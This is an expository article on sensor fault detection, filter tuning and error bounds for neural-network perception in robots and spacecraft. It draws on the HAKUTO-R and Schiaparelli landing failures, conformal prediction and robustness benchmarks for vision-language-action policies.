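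*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius from past forecast errors. It divides each error by its predicted size and takes a high quantile, so that, for example, 95 errors in 100 fall inside. It penalizes size to keep the radius from growing needlessly, and poor calibration to keep it from collapsing. The true outcome of a forecast eventually becomes known, but the true state is seldom available to a navigation filter. If the designer measured the filter's errors against its own biased sensor, the errors would look small and she would choose too small a radius.

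Designers usually choose a filter's radius by trying several on recorded or simulated runs where the truth is known and keeping the one with the lowest error. Both 2026 robot studies did this, and *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* lists its radius, which is still too cautious, as something to improve. *WRAP* chose from eight values between 0 and 5, separately for each filter, because the values depend on the units and scaling of the noise and don't transfer to another machine. For each group of quadcopter flights, it chose the radii using other flights from the same dataset. A radius chosen this way covers the kinds of error in those runs, so a designer who tuned the filter for a robot's satellite receiver in open fields would have to retune it before sending the robot between tall buildings.

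## Telling a faulty sensor from a wrong model

If a filter wasn't tuned for a kind of error, the only sign of that error may be a reading that disagrees with the prediction, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. The agent should ignore the reading if the sensor has failed, but keep it and correct the prediction if the model is wrong. Two spacecraft, one at the Moon and one at Mars, crashed after their software made the wrong choice.

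### Measuring how surprising a reading is

A residual of half a metre is alarming in a filter that expects errors of 5 cm and unremarkable in one that expects errors of a metre. The usual test therefore divides the squared residual by the variance that the filter predicts for it. In the notation of the filter equations,

d = (y − x⁻)² / (P⁻ + R).

The usual name for d is the normalised innovation squared. If a sensor returns several numbers at once, the residual is a vector r with predicted covariance matrix S, and d = rᵀS⁻¹r, which accounts for correlated errors.

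If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, d follows a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. The sum has one term for each number in the reading, and its average equals the number of terms. The designer chooses a threshold according to how many false alarms she will accept. For a single number, d exceeds 3.84 in 5 per cent of sound readings and 6.63 in 1 per cent. For two numbers, *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) gives the corresponding thresholds as 5.99 and 9.21.

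The drone's ordinary reading of 9.7 m, against a prediction of 9.5 m, gives d = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. The 2 m drop at the edge of the van gives d = 80. A residual of half a metre gives d = 5, which fails the 5 per cent test but passes the 1 per cent test. If the sensor suddenly develops a half-metre bias on top of its ordinary noise, the 1 per cent test fails to flag the first biased reading nearly two times in three.

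A looser threshold catches more faults but soon produces too many false alarms. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose inertial sensors may deliver 1,000 readings a second. Testing every reading at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms a second.

A run of residuals allows a much more sensitive test than a single one. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026), a paper on an eel-like soft robot, averages d over a window and compares the average with an upper and a lower limit. For windows of 100 single-number readings, the average should lie between about 0.74 and 1.30 in 95 per cent of cases. If the drone's sensor noise is really 20 cm instead of 10, d averages 2. About 93 per cent of individual readings still pass the 1 per cent test, but the average of 100 readings is nearly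 always above the upper limit. An average below the lower limit means that the filter overestimates its uncertainty.

Squaring discards the sign of each residual, so this test can miss a small steady error. The drone's unmodelled load raises the average of d only from 1 to 1.2, which is within the limits, but it shows clearly in the plain average of a hundred residuals. A designer should therefore track both averages.

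Good residuals do not prove that the estimate is good. When the true state is known, as in a simulation, the designer can normalise the estimation error in the same way. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) did this for a simulated system that tracks drones by their mobile-phone signals. The result averaged 23.29 instead of the expected 4, even though the filter's figure for speed noise came from measured errors. The paper concludes that no sensor-noise setting would make the filter's stated uncertainty credible, because the filter's motion model assumed constant velocity and a fixed height.

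### What a gate assumes

A gate applies the residual test to each reading and discards those that fail. This protects the estimate from a stray echo or a glitch in the electronics. But the test only measures disagreement between the reading and the model's prediction, and the gate always treats the model as right and the reading as wrong.

Even when that assumption holds, a gate can make tracking less accurate. In a simulation by Or, a tracker with a perfectly correct model ran 1,200 trials of 120 steps each. Without a gate, its typical position error was 3.3 units. A gate meant to reject 5 per cent of readings rejected 6.4 per cent, and the error rose to 5.4 units, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

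Gating also distorts the statistics that designers use to check the filter, because removing the largest residuals makes the rest look too good. For two-number readings and a 5 per cent gate, the average of d falls from 2 to 1.685. If the tracker also picks the closer of two candidate readings each time, the average falls to 0.91. A self-tuning filter designed for an average of 2 responds to the low figure by reducing its noise setting. In the simulation, such a filter cut the setting to about 80 per cent of the true value and then rejected 9 per cent of readings, all of them valid. Comparing the average with 1.685 instead of 2 brought the setting back to within about 4 per cent of the true value.

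A gate can also keep rejecting a sensor's readings. After a rejection, the filter still predicts but does not correct, so its uncertainty grows and the gate widens. The drone's 1 per cent gate starts at 58 cm either side of the prediction. If the drone flies from the yard over a large flat roof 2 m high, the gate rejects the first readings but widens past 2 m by about the 19th reading. The filter then accepts a reading and its estimate jumps to it. If the designer had assumed gusts of 1 cm per step instead of 18 cm, the gate would need about 5,900 readings to widen that far, or ten minutes at ten readings a second. A gate fixed at 58 cm might never accept the sensor's readings again.

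The thresholds are only as reliable as the filter's stated uncertainty. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) uses a neural network to correct a filter that wrongly treats motion noise and sensor noise as unrelated. On 1,500 simulated runs, 95.4 per cent of the corrected filter's residuals passed the 95 per cent test and 99.1 per cent passed the 99 per cent test, so the false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5 and 1 per cent. The paper's simulated sensor faults were 9 to 11 times the normal noise, which made them far easier to catch than a slow drift.

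### HAKUTO-R rejects a working altimeter

On 26 April 2023 (JST), the Japanese company ispace tried to land its HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander on the Moon. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, on the way to its landing site. The measured altitude rose sharply, as it should have, because the ground had dropped away.

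The measurement differed from the software's own estimate by more than the allowed limit, so the software classified the altimeter as faulty and discarded its data from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre a second, and its estimated altitude reached zero when it was actually about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. Without the altimeter's data, the software could not correct errors in its inertial estimate, which may be why a 3 km cliff led to a 5 km error.

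ispace included the filter to keep the lander stable if a hardware problem produced a false altitude, since reacting to every altimeter glitch is also dangerous. ispace changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The change made a wrong prediction more likely, but the rule for handling disagreements between the prediction and the altimeter still allowed only for altimeter errors.

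The lack of ground contact at the end of the descent was also evidence against the altitude estimate. An estimate of zero implies contact within seconds, so the evidence grew with every second that passed without it. At less than 1 metre a second, the remaining 5 km would have taken well over an hour.

### Schiaparelli accepts a saturated gyroscope

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, entered the atmosphere of Mars on 19 October 2016. In *EXOMARS 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) reports the findings of the inquiry he chaired as ESA's inspector general. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and set the lander swinging faster than its gyroscopes could measure. The inertial unit raised a flag to show that it had *saturated*, meaning the true rotation rate was beyond its range.

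While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The flag lasted about a second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The project's engineers had expected 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this when they accepted the unit. By the time the flag cleared, the estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down. At the same rate, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of two or three degrees, and the investigators think the landing would then probably have succeeded.

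Schiaparelli calculated its orientation by adding up gyroscope readings, so the readings entered the prediction and not the correction. A reading used for prediction has no residual of its own, so no gate blocked this error. The error could show up only later, in a comparison with another sensor.

That comparison came when the radar switched on, about a minute after the parachute opened. Radar measures distance along its beam, and the software converted this distance to altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the beam's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a beam distance of 5 km would become an altitude of about −4.8 km. The software checked the radar against the inertial estimate, and the check failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. This combined the radar's correct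 distances with the wrong orientation.

An altitude below ground satisfied the condition for releasing the parachute. It also satisfied the condition for switching off the engines, which depended on altitude and speed together. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), and the lander fell from about 3.7 km, hitting the ground at roughly 540 km/h.

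Although HAKUTO-R discarded good data and Schiaparelli accepted bad data, both engineering teams had prepared for a fault in the instrument that measured distance to the ground, but not for an error in the estimate they compared it with. The Schiaparelli inquiry found that the software had detected the inconsistency but "was instructed to mix inconsistent information". Stricter gating would not have helped Schiaparelli, because it would have rejected readings from the working radar.

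### How repeated readings shift the odds

Bayes' rule shows what the software should make of a disagreement that persists. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe either spacecraft. A lander's altimeter reading jumps by 3 km, and the designer considers three explanations:

- an erratic altimeter fault, after which readings could fall anywhere in a 10 km range;
- an altimeter fault that adds a constant 3 km to every reading;
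- a wrong terrain model, with the ground really 3 km lower than the lander's software assumes.

After the jump, she gives odds of 9 to 1 to 1 to an erratic altimeter fault, a constant altimeter fault and a wrong terrain model, so the probability that the altimeter is at fault is 10/11, or 91 per cent. The next reading falls within 50 m of where a steady 3 km offset would put it. The probability of such a match is 0.95 if the terrain model is wrong or the altimeter has a constant fault, but only 0.01 if the fault is erratic. The match therefore divides the odds of an erratic fault by 95 relative to the other two explanations, and the probability that the altimeter is at fault drops to 52 per cent.

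The starting odds depend on how well the designer knows the route. The table shows the probability of an altimeter fault if she considers a terrain error ten times less likely, because the route is well surveyed, or ten times more likely, because the landing site changed after the last simulations.

| Matching readings after the jump | Well-surveyed route | Middle case | Changed route |
|---|---|---|---|
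| 0 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1 | 92% | 52% | 10% |
| 2 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

One or two matching readings are enough to rule out an erratic fault. After that, more readings of the same kind add nothing, because a constant fault and a lower ground level predict the same sequence. Only a different kind of evidence can distinguish them. If a second altimeter of another make shows the same jump, that favours the terrain explanation, because otherwise the same fault must have occurred in both at once. A terrain map showing a crater rim at that point would also favour it.

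A gate that never readmits a sensor behaves as if an error in the terrain model had a prior probability of zero. Always blaming the model would be just as bad. When ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025, the company traced the cause this time to the laser range finder itself.

### Designing for both explanations

One remedy for a lockout is to keep testing a rejected sensor and let it return. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) labels each data stream healthy, suspect or faulty. A stream becomes suspect after it fails the residual test or delivers too few readings several times in a row, and faulty if this continues. It moves back towards healthy after enough good samples. When the filter's uncertainty is large, the method declares no new faults, because the residual is then weak evidence about the sensor.

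This would not have been enough for HAKUTO-R if the software still rejected every new reading that disagreed with its wrong estimate. The software also needs to compare the rejected readings with one another. After the lander passed the cliff, a working altimeter's readings would have fallen by the distance the lander descended between them. Readings from an altimeter stuck at one value are also consistent with one another, so the test should check whether the readings follow the lander's movements, for example when the engines change its rate of descent.

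Another remedy is to keep both explanations until the evidence favours one. The designer can run two filters, one that ignores the altimeter and one that accepts it and lowers the assumed ground by 3 km. Each filter keeps a running product of the probabilities it gave to all the readings, including those it did not use. The ratio of the two products, multiplied by the prior odds, gives the current odds between the two explanations. Radar systems that track many aircraft use a similar method called multiple-hypothesis tracking. The number of combinations grows with every doubtful reading, so the software has to drop the least likely ones, and a hypothesis dropped too early is lost just as a gated reading is.

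Physical limits provide tests that do not depend on the filter's stated uncertainty. The checks Tolker-Nielsen recommends include whether altitude is negative, whether it has changed from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second, and whether vertical acceleration during the final descent exceeds gravity. The report also recommends checking the orientation and comparing the descent with the planned timeline. The lander's radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which contradicted an upside-down orientation because the radar would then have pointed at the sky.

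These checks show that an estimate is impossible, but the lander still needs a better one. The inquiry thought Schiaparelli might have been able to land with the equipment it had, for instance by using the radar to work out its tilt. That would have required an alternative landing mode, which the designers had not written.

The last rule is that software should treat a period of sensor saturation as missing data and increase its uncertainty accordingly. A gyroscope at its limit shows only that the true rate is at or beyond that limit, and a saturation flag that outlasts the event shows even less. If the rate could plausibly have been off by 100 degrees a second, then after one second the orientation is uncertain by about 100 degrees. A filter with that much uncertainty would give great weight to the next independent evidence about which way is down. Schiaparelli's software treated a saturated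 reading as an ordinary measurement, so its landing sequence relied on a badly wrong orientation.

### Detecting a fault without locating it

On both landers, a comparison failed, and the failure had more than one possible cause. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which establishes what is wrong. Identification needs more redundancy than detection, and satellite navigation illustrates how much more.

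A satellite navigation receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position, because it must solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Many aircraft receivers also check the signals against one another, which is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. With five satellites, the receiver can test whether all five distances fit one position. If one satellite is faulty, they normally won't, but any four of them still fit some position perfectly, so the receiver cannot identify the faulty one. With six, it can identify the faulty satellite by leaving out each in turn, because the remaining five agree only when the faulty one is missing.

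The same counting applies to other sensors. If a state has n unknowns and each independent sensor contributes one number, detecting up to k faults takes n + k sensors and locating them takes n + 2k, provided the geometry is good and the noise is small. With one unknown and one fault, two sensors can detect the fault and three can locate it. Satellite positioning has four unknowns, so detecting one faulty satellite takes five satellites and locating it takes six. For two simultaneous faults, the numbers are six and eight.

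Even with enough satellites, a large position error may barely affect the fit if they are bunched together in the sky. Aircraft receivers therefore calculate a *protection level*, the largest position error that a fault could plausibly cause without failing the test. If this exceeds the limit for the operation, which is 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) for a basic instrument approach, the receiver warns the crew that it cannot provide the check. As with the three radio towers, the test cannot detect a spoofer that forges all the signals to agree with one another.

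Perception systems contain many different components, so Antonante and colleagues describe them with a *diagnostic graph*, which links each possible failure to the tests it could affect. A system is *κ-diagnosable* if the test results always identify every active failure when there are at most κ. This holds exactly when no two sets of up to κ failures can produce the same results. A simple example is a system with three sensors, A, B and C, that a designer compares in pairs.

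| What is faulty | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pass | pass | pass |
| A | fail | fail | pass |
| B | fail | pass | fail |
| C | pass | fail | fail |
| A and B, with the same error | pass | fail | fail |

If the tests are reliable, each single fault produces its own pattern of results, so the system is 1-diagnosable. It is not 2-diagnosable, because a shared error in A and B produces the same pattern as a fault in C.

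In one of the paper's examples, a car has a lidar obstacle detector, a camera obstacle detector and a module that combines their results. One test compares the lidar's obstacles with the camera's, and another compares the camera's with the combined list. If both tests fail, the camera detector may be wrong, or the lidar detector and the combining module may both be wrong. If we assume that at most one module is faulty, it must be the camera detector.

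The paper's basic method similarly looks for the smallest set of failures that explains the results. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) goes further and assumes only one fault at a time. Both approaches are reasonable if faults are rare and independent. Fog that blinds a camera and a lidar together violates independence, and if both sensors miss the same obstacle, a test that compares their outputs passes.

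*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, takes the idea of diagnosability from computers whose processors test one another. In such a graph, a designer can also list the model as a component that may fail. For HAKUTO-R, the terrain assumption and the altimeter would then be two possible sources of failure, with a single test between them. The designer could see before launch that this test cannot distinguish the two failures, and add a second altimeter or a terrain map to do so. This only works for failures she thinks of, although Antonante and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown failure" to each component.

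The researchers tested their monitors in a driving simulator on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The monitors typically ran in less than five milliseconds and, in some realistic scenarios, detected failures early enough for the car to stop before an accident. The researchers chose which faults to recreate, so the results don't show how the monitors would perform on a failure that nobody had listed.

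An agent also needs its diagnosis in time to act on it. *Runtime Verification* (2026), lecture notes on monitoring systems while they run, distinguishes faults that an observer will eventually detect from faults that it will detect within a fixed number of steps. In one example, a system may behave normally for any length of time after an error before showing a symptom. A monitor will eventually catch the error, but no fixed number of steps is guaranteed to be enough. Schiaparelli's radar switched on at 14:46:19 and the software released the parachute at 14:46:49, so a check that relied on the radar had 30 seconds to find the error in the lander's orientation.

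## Bounding the errors of neural-network perception

The monitors tested on Apollo treat a camera's obstacle detector as a part that either works or fails. A designer who wants to steer by such a detector also has to know how large its errors can be. For the drone's range sensor, one line of the sensor model gives that limit. A neural network that turns images into estimates has no such line, so the designer has to bound its errors another way.

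### Why a network comes without a sensor model

The drone's range sensor returns one number, so its sensor model can be as short as "the height, give or take 10 cm". A modest camera returns a million pixel values, which depend on the height, the sunlight, the length of the grass and the dirt on the lens, so nobody can write down the probability of each picture at each height.

Designers therefore work in the opposite direction, collecting pictures taken at known heights and adjusting the network's parameters until its output is close to the recorded height. What the network has learned about heights and pictures is spread over millions of parameters and depends on which pictures the designers happened to collect. A Carnegie Mellon doctoral thesis uses "context" for all the factors that a perception system does not compensate for, and argues that designers cannot know them in advance.

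A designer can still treat the camera and network as one instrument and measure its errors. In *CPS*, a description of a University of Pennsylvania research project, Matni calls this a "noisy virtual sensor". But Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* that its errors can be wildly biased and depend on the state, unlike the independent noise in control textbooks. Suppose a network overestimates the height by 30 cm whenever the drone's own shadow is in the picture. On a sunny day, every height estimate in the last few metres of a landing has the same error, so averaging the estimates does not reduce it.

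Many networks also attach a confidence score to their output, but this score is not an error bound. A network that classifies pictures computes a raw score for each class, takes the exponential of each and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. If the raw scores for "empty road", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" are 6, 2 and 1, the confidence in "empty road" is 98 per cent. Training pushes these percentages towards the right frequencies on the training data, but the calculation does not compare a new picture with those data. A *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it receives in use, can even raise the confidence. If glare doubled all three raw scores, the confidence in "empty road" would rise to 99.96 per cent.

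The score also applies to a label, not a distance in metres, and an object a detector misses gets no score.

### How far robot policies fall when conditions change

A *vision-language-action model* is a network that takes camera images, a written instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs the robot's next few movements. It usually produces no separate estimate to check against the truth. Researchers therefore measure how often it completes a task, and how far that rate falls when they change the test conditions.

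Most of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks nearly repeat its training tasks, with the objects moved by amounts too small to see. Policies that score above 90 per cent on LIBERO collapsed when the objects were moved farther. Two of the three tested, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed on air. These policies had apparently learned the objects' usual positions more than how to recognise the objects.

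*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models while changing seven conditions one at a time. Two newer papers use the same test. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao et al., 2026) ran six released systems through about 10,000 altered episodes each, three times over, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the seven conditions.

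| Policy | Tested in | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Lighting | Objects rearranged | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94 | 16 | 7 | 80 | 70 | 61 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97 | 60 | 37 | 86 | 77 | 82 |
| π0.5 | Wang and colleagues | 97 | 71 | 75 | 97 | 86 | 86 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Wang and colleagues | 98 | 64 | 38 | 95 | 75 | 84 |
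| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98 | 61 | 96 | 87 | 58 | 91 |

Changed lighting lowers the scores of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 by 3 points or less, but it lowers ΔWAM's by 11, about as much as the older OpenVLA-OFT's. ΔWAM does best when the arm starts in another pose, losing only 2 points. A moved camera still greatly lowers the score of every policy in the table. Across the six systems in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, success averaged 95 per cent under changed lighting and 58 per cent with a moved camera. This difference could not be predicted from the scores under unaltered conditions, which all lay between 96.5 and 98.1 per cent. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest unaltered score but the lowest with a moved camera, at 40 per cent, though its results have not yet been verified.

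Geometry explains much of the difference. Brighter light changes the colours in a picture but leaves every object in the same place. If a camera 1 m from the table turns by 5 degrees, everything in its picture shifts by the equivalent of about 9 cm, so a policy that has learned to reach for a place in the picture will miss. The contrast is largest for the policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Changes in lighting, background and sensor noise each lowered its success rate by less than 2 percentage points, but moving the camera lowered it from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent.

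A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the outside camera, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of episodes. However, in the simulations in *RoboLab* (2026), policies often needed the wrist camera to be close to its normal position to succeed, though they tolerated shifts of the outside camera fairly well.

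Training can make a policy less sensitive to new camera positions. In a simulated test with positions absent from training, π0.5 lost 16 points, while *VersaCamVLA* (2026), a policy built to accept different camera arrangements, lost less than 1. Results on real robots are more mixed. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a policy to choose the same movements from different views. From new camera positions, this policy succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, but in only 14 of 30 at a task with headphones and a stand. A policy given ordinary training with several cameras succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at the headphone task. The headphones need fine alignment, and their depth is hard to judge from some angles.

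A policy that performs well without an instruction may still fail when the instruction contains competing text. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction and found that it did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks, which suggests that it was ignoring the text. But when Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added competing text to the instruction in *LIBERO-MOR*, even the mildest form cut the same policy's success to 0.5 per cent of its normal level. Five of the seven policies they tested kept at least 60 per cent. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, a separate and harder set of paraphrases lowered the six systems' scores by 16 to 45 points.

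*LIBERO-MOR* is also the broadest of these tests, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths and 93,800 episodes. Success rates were 79 to 97 per cent without disturbance and averaged 40 to 63 per cent with it. Hiding part of the view reduced success the most. Success sometimes dropped suddenly as a disturbance got stronger. Under motion blur, π0.5 kept 67 per cent of its normal success rate at the mild setting, 36 per cent at the medium setting and 0.5 per cent at the strong setting.

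A disturbance can change which runs succeed without changing the success rate. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one policy on four simulated household tasks, then repeated each run with the same starting conditions and a single change. Under one camera shift, four of the 80 runs went from success to failure and four went from failure to success, so the success rate stayed the same.

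Nearly all these figures come from simulation, and each depends on how strong a disturbance the researchers chose. There is no common scale for comparing a camera rotation with a halving of the light, so the ranking of conditions is less certain than the individual drops. Designers can use the tests to decide what to keep fixed, above all the camera mount, but an average success rate does not bound the error in the next image.

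### A bound from past errors

*Split conformal prediction* uses a sample of measured errors to set a limit on the next one. It needs no sensor model and makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. If a network estimates the drone's distance from a landing pad, the designer proceeds as follows.

1. She trains the network and then leaves it unchanged.
2. She collects n new pictures with known distances, which the network did not see in training.
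3. She computes the size of the network's error on each.
4. She sorts the errors and takes the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the share of misses she will accept.
5. She reports each new estimate give or take that error.

With 199 pictures and ε = 0.05, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest error is 39 cm, the drone treats each new estimate as correct to within 39 cm.

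The proof assumes that the 199 old errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to hold any of the 200 ranks. It exceeds the 190th smallest of the old errors only if it is among the ten largest of the 200, which has probability 10/200, or 5 per cent. The bound holds even for a poor network, though it will be wide.

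The 95 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn, so the bound from any one set may cover more or less than 95 per cent of new errors. To be 99 per cent sure that her bound covers at least 95 per cent, she has to take the 196th smallest error instead of the 190th.

The guarantee also averages over all kinds of picture. Suppose 8 of the 199 calibration pictures show fog and the network is wildly wrong on every one. Their errors are then among the nine above the bound. The guarantee still holds overall, but the bound fails practically every time on a foggy day. The designer can calibrate separately on foggy pictures if she has enough of them. A 95 per cent bound needs at least 19, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of errors.

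If conditions change after calibration, the errors are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee stops holding without any warning. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 cm until a hard landing bends the camera mount, which adds 30 cm to every estimate. The drone still reports an error bound of 39 cm, but only about 67 per cent of errors now fall within it.

### When the controller chooses the pictures

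A robot's own movements can break exchangeability even if nothing in its surroundings changes. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei et al., 2024) describes the problem for a legged robot crossing a room full of chairs. A network draws a box around each obstacle, and a planner finds a path between the boxes. Suppose the designer records the network's errors along these paths and enlarges every box by the resulting conformal bound. The planner then chooses different paths to avoid the larger boxes, so the robot sees the chairs from positions missing from the calibration data. The bound was correct for the original paths but may fail on the new ones. Recalibrating on the new paths changes the boxes, and therefore the paths, again.

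Dixit and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on whole rooms instead of single pictures. For each calibration room, they find the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every obstacle from every position the robot could occupy. This gives one number per room that does not depend on the robot's path. They sort these numbers and choose one by rank, as before, with a margin that makes them 99 per cent sure of the result. In a new room, boxes enlarged by this amount cover the obstacles from all positions at once with the chosen probability.

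This stronger guarantee lets the robot undo some of the enlargement. As it walks, it marks as occupied only the space inside the boxes from every view so far. If each set of boxes contains the obstacles, so does their overlap. With a separate 5 per cent risk for each picture, this would be unsafe, because one bad box could erase an obstacle from the map.

In 100 new simulated rooms, the system mistook part of an obstacle for free space in a smaller share of rooms than the chosen limit at every setting. A version calibrated on the average over positions exceeded its limit at every setting. Dixit and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot among 30 arrangements of real chairs. Across the experiments, they report up to 40 per cent better safety than other methods, with modestly fewer tasks completed.

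The guarantee requires that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, that the obstacles stand still, that the robot knows its own position and that the planner is safe when its map is right. Calibrating on rooms with chairs therefore gives no guarantee for a room with a glass table or a walking person. The researchers could not check infinitely many positions, so they used a fixed sample and had the planner use the same one. Because the bound covers the worst position, it can also block usable gaps. If it adds 30 cm to each side of every box, a 90 cm gap between two chairs shrinks to 30 cm, and the robot has to find another way until further views shrink the boxes.

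*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a method that adjusts the bound while the system runs. After each prediction, the method checks whether the bound held. With a target of 5 per cent misses and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the ε used for the next bound by 0.0095, which widens the bound, and a success raises ε by 0.0005. Nineteen successes therefore balance one miss, and over a long run the share of misses approaches 5 per cent however the data change. But the method needs the true value after each prediction, and a drone seldom knows its true distance from the pad until it lands. The misses can also cluster, for example in the first minute of fog.

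### Proving the controller safe for a stated error

A designer can also start from the controller and work out how large a perception error it can tolerate. A *perception contract* specifies a region of the state space and a limit on the perception error in that region. The controller is provably safe as long as the error stays within the limit throughout the region.

For example, suppose a car must stay within 1 m of the centre of its lane. At each step it moves back by half of its perceived offset, and wind pushes it sideways by up to 0.2 m. If the perceived offset is wrong by at most E, the true offset after one step is at most

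0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × E + 0.2 metres.

This is no more than 1 m as long as E is at most 0.6 m. The contract therefore requires the network's error to be at most 0.6 m whenever the car is within 1 m of the centre. If the car starts inside this region, the error limit applies, so the car is still inside after the next step, and likewise after every later step. Because the limit covers the whole region, the proof holds whatever images the controller's choices produce. If the error reaches 0.8 m, the offset can grow to 1.1 m, where the contract no longer limits the error.

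Sun and colleagues apply this principle to cases where a single limit would be too crude. They run the perception system at known states, record its errors, and fit a statistical model (a Gaussian process) that predicts the error from the perceived state. For each perceived state, the model gives an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95 per cent probability and that is larger where the network is less reliable.

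The controller is a second neural network, and a third represents a *barrier function* h, which is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. Training looks for a controller and a barrier that together satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −0.1 h

at every state in the ellipsoid. If h may fall by at most a tenth of its value per second, it can never reach zero, so the system never leaves the safe region.

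If training cannot satisfy the condition somewhere, the ellipsoid there is probably too large. The method then collects more perception data around that point and tries again. This concentrates the measurements near the edge of the safe region, where accuracy matters most. If several attempts fail, the method returns a list of the perceived states that caused the failures. For instance, the network may give the same output for two very different states, so no controller can respond correctly to both.

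The tests used a simple vehicle, a pole balanced on a cart, and a car that used a neural network to find its lane in a driving simulator. In trials that all started close to danger, controllers that treated the perceived state as correct left the safe region within ten seconds in 58, 85 and 61 per cent of runs, respectively. With enough perception data, the method found controllers that tolerated the errors.

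The proof assumes that the ellipsoid always contains the true state, but the model gives only a 95 per cent probability of this for each state taken alone. If the misses were independent, a run of 100 steps would have a 0.6 per cent chance of having no misses. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for whole trajectories needs further theory. Training also checks the barrier condition only at sampled states, so it does not establish that the condition holds between them. Finally, the perception errors come from one set of surroundings, and the certificate would not apply to the different errors that new lane markings or a low sun would cause.

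### Detecting unfamiliar input and impending failure

Each of these bounds depends on conditions staying as they were during calibration, so a robot needs a way to detect changes. The residual tests in the last section require a prediction of the next observation, which a policy that maps images directly to movements doesn't produce. For such policies, researchers instead examine the network's internal signals and output.

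*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines one detector of each kind. The first measures how far the numbers in the network's last layer before the output (its *features*) are from their average over the training data. It uses the formula for the squared residual of a sensor that returns several numbers, rᵀS⁻¹r, but here r is the difference from the training average and S is the spread of the training features. The second detector compares successive plans. The policy plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. If the two keep disagreeing where they overlap, the policy is probably failing.

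The detectors complement each other because unfamiliar input and failure don't always occur together. A robot may succeed at its task on a tablecloth it has never seen, or dither and fail in a scene that looks ordinary. Neither detector needs recordings of failures, which can be expensive and dangerous to collect.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two policies on six tasks with real robots, with about 80 runs for each policy. They scored the detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that raises alarms at random scores about the share of runs that failed. The combined detector scored 1.00 with the smaller policy, X-VLA, on a kitchen task, but 0.63 with π0.5 on a task with cups. On a task with blocks, the plan comparison alone scored higher than the combined detector for both policies.

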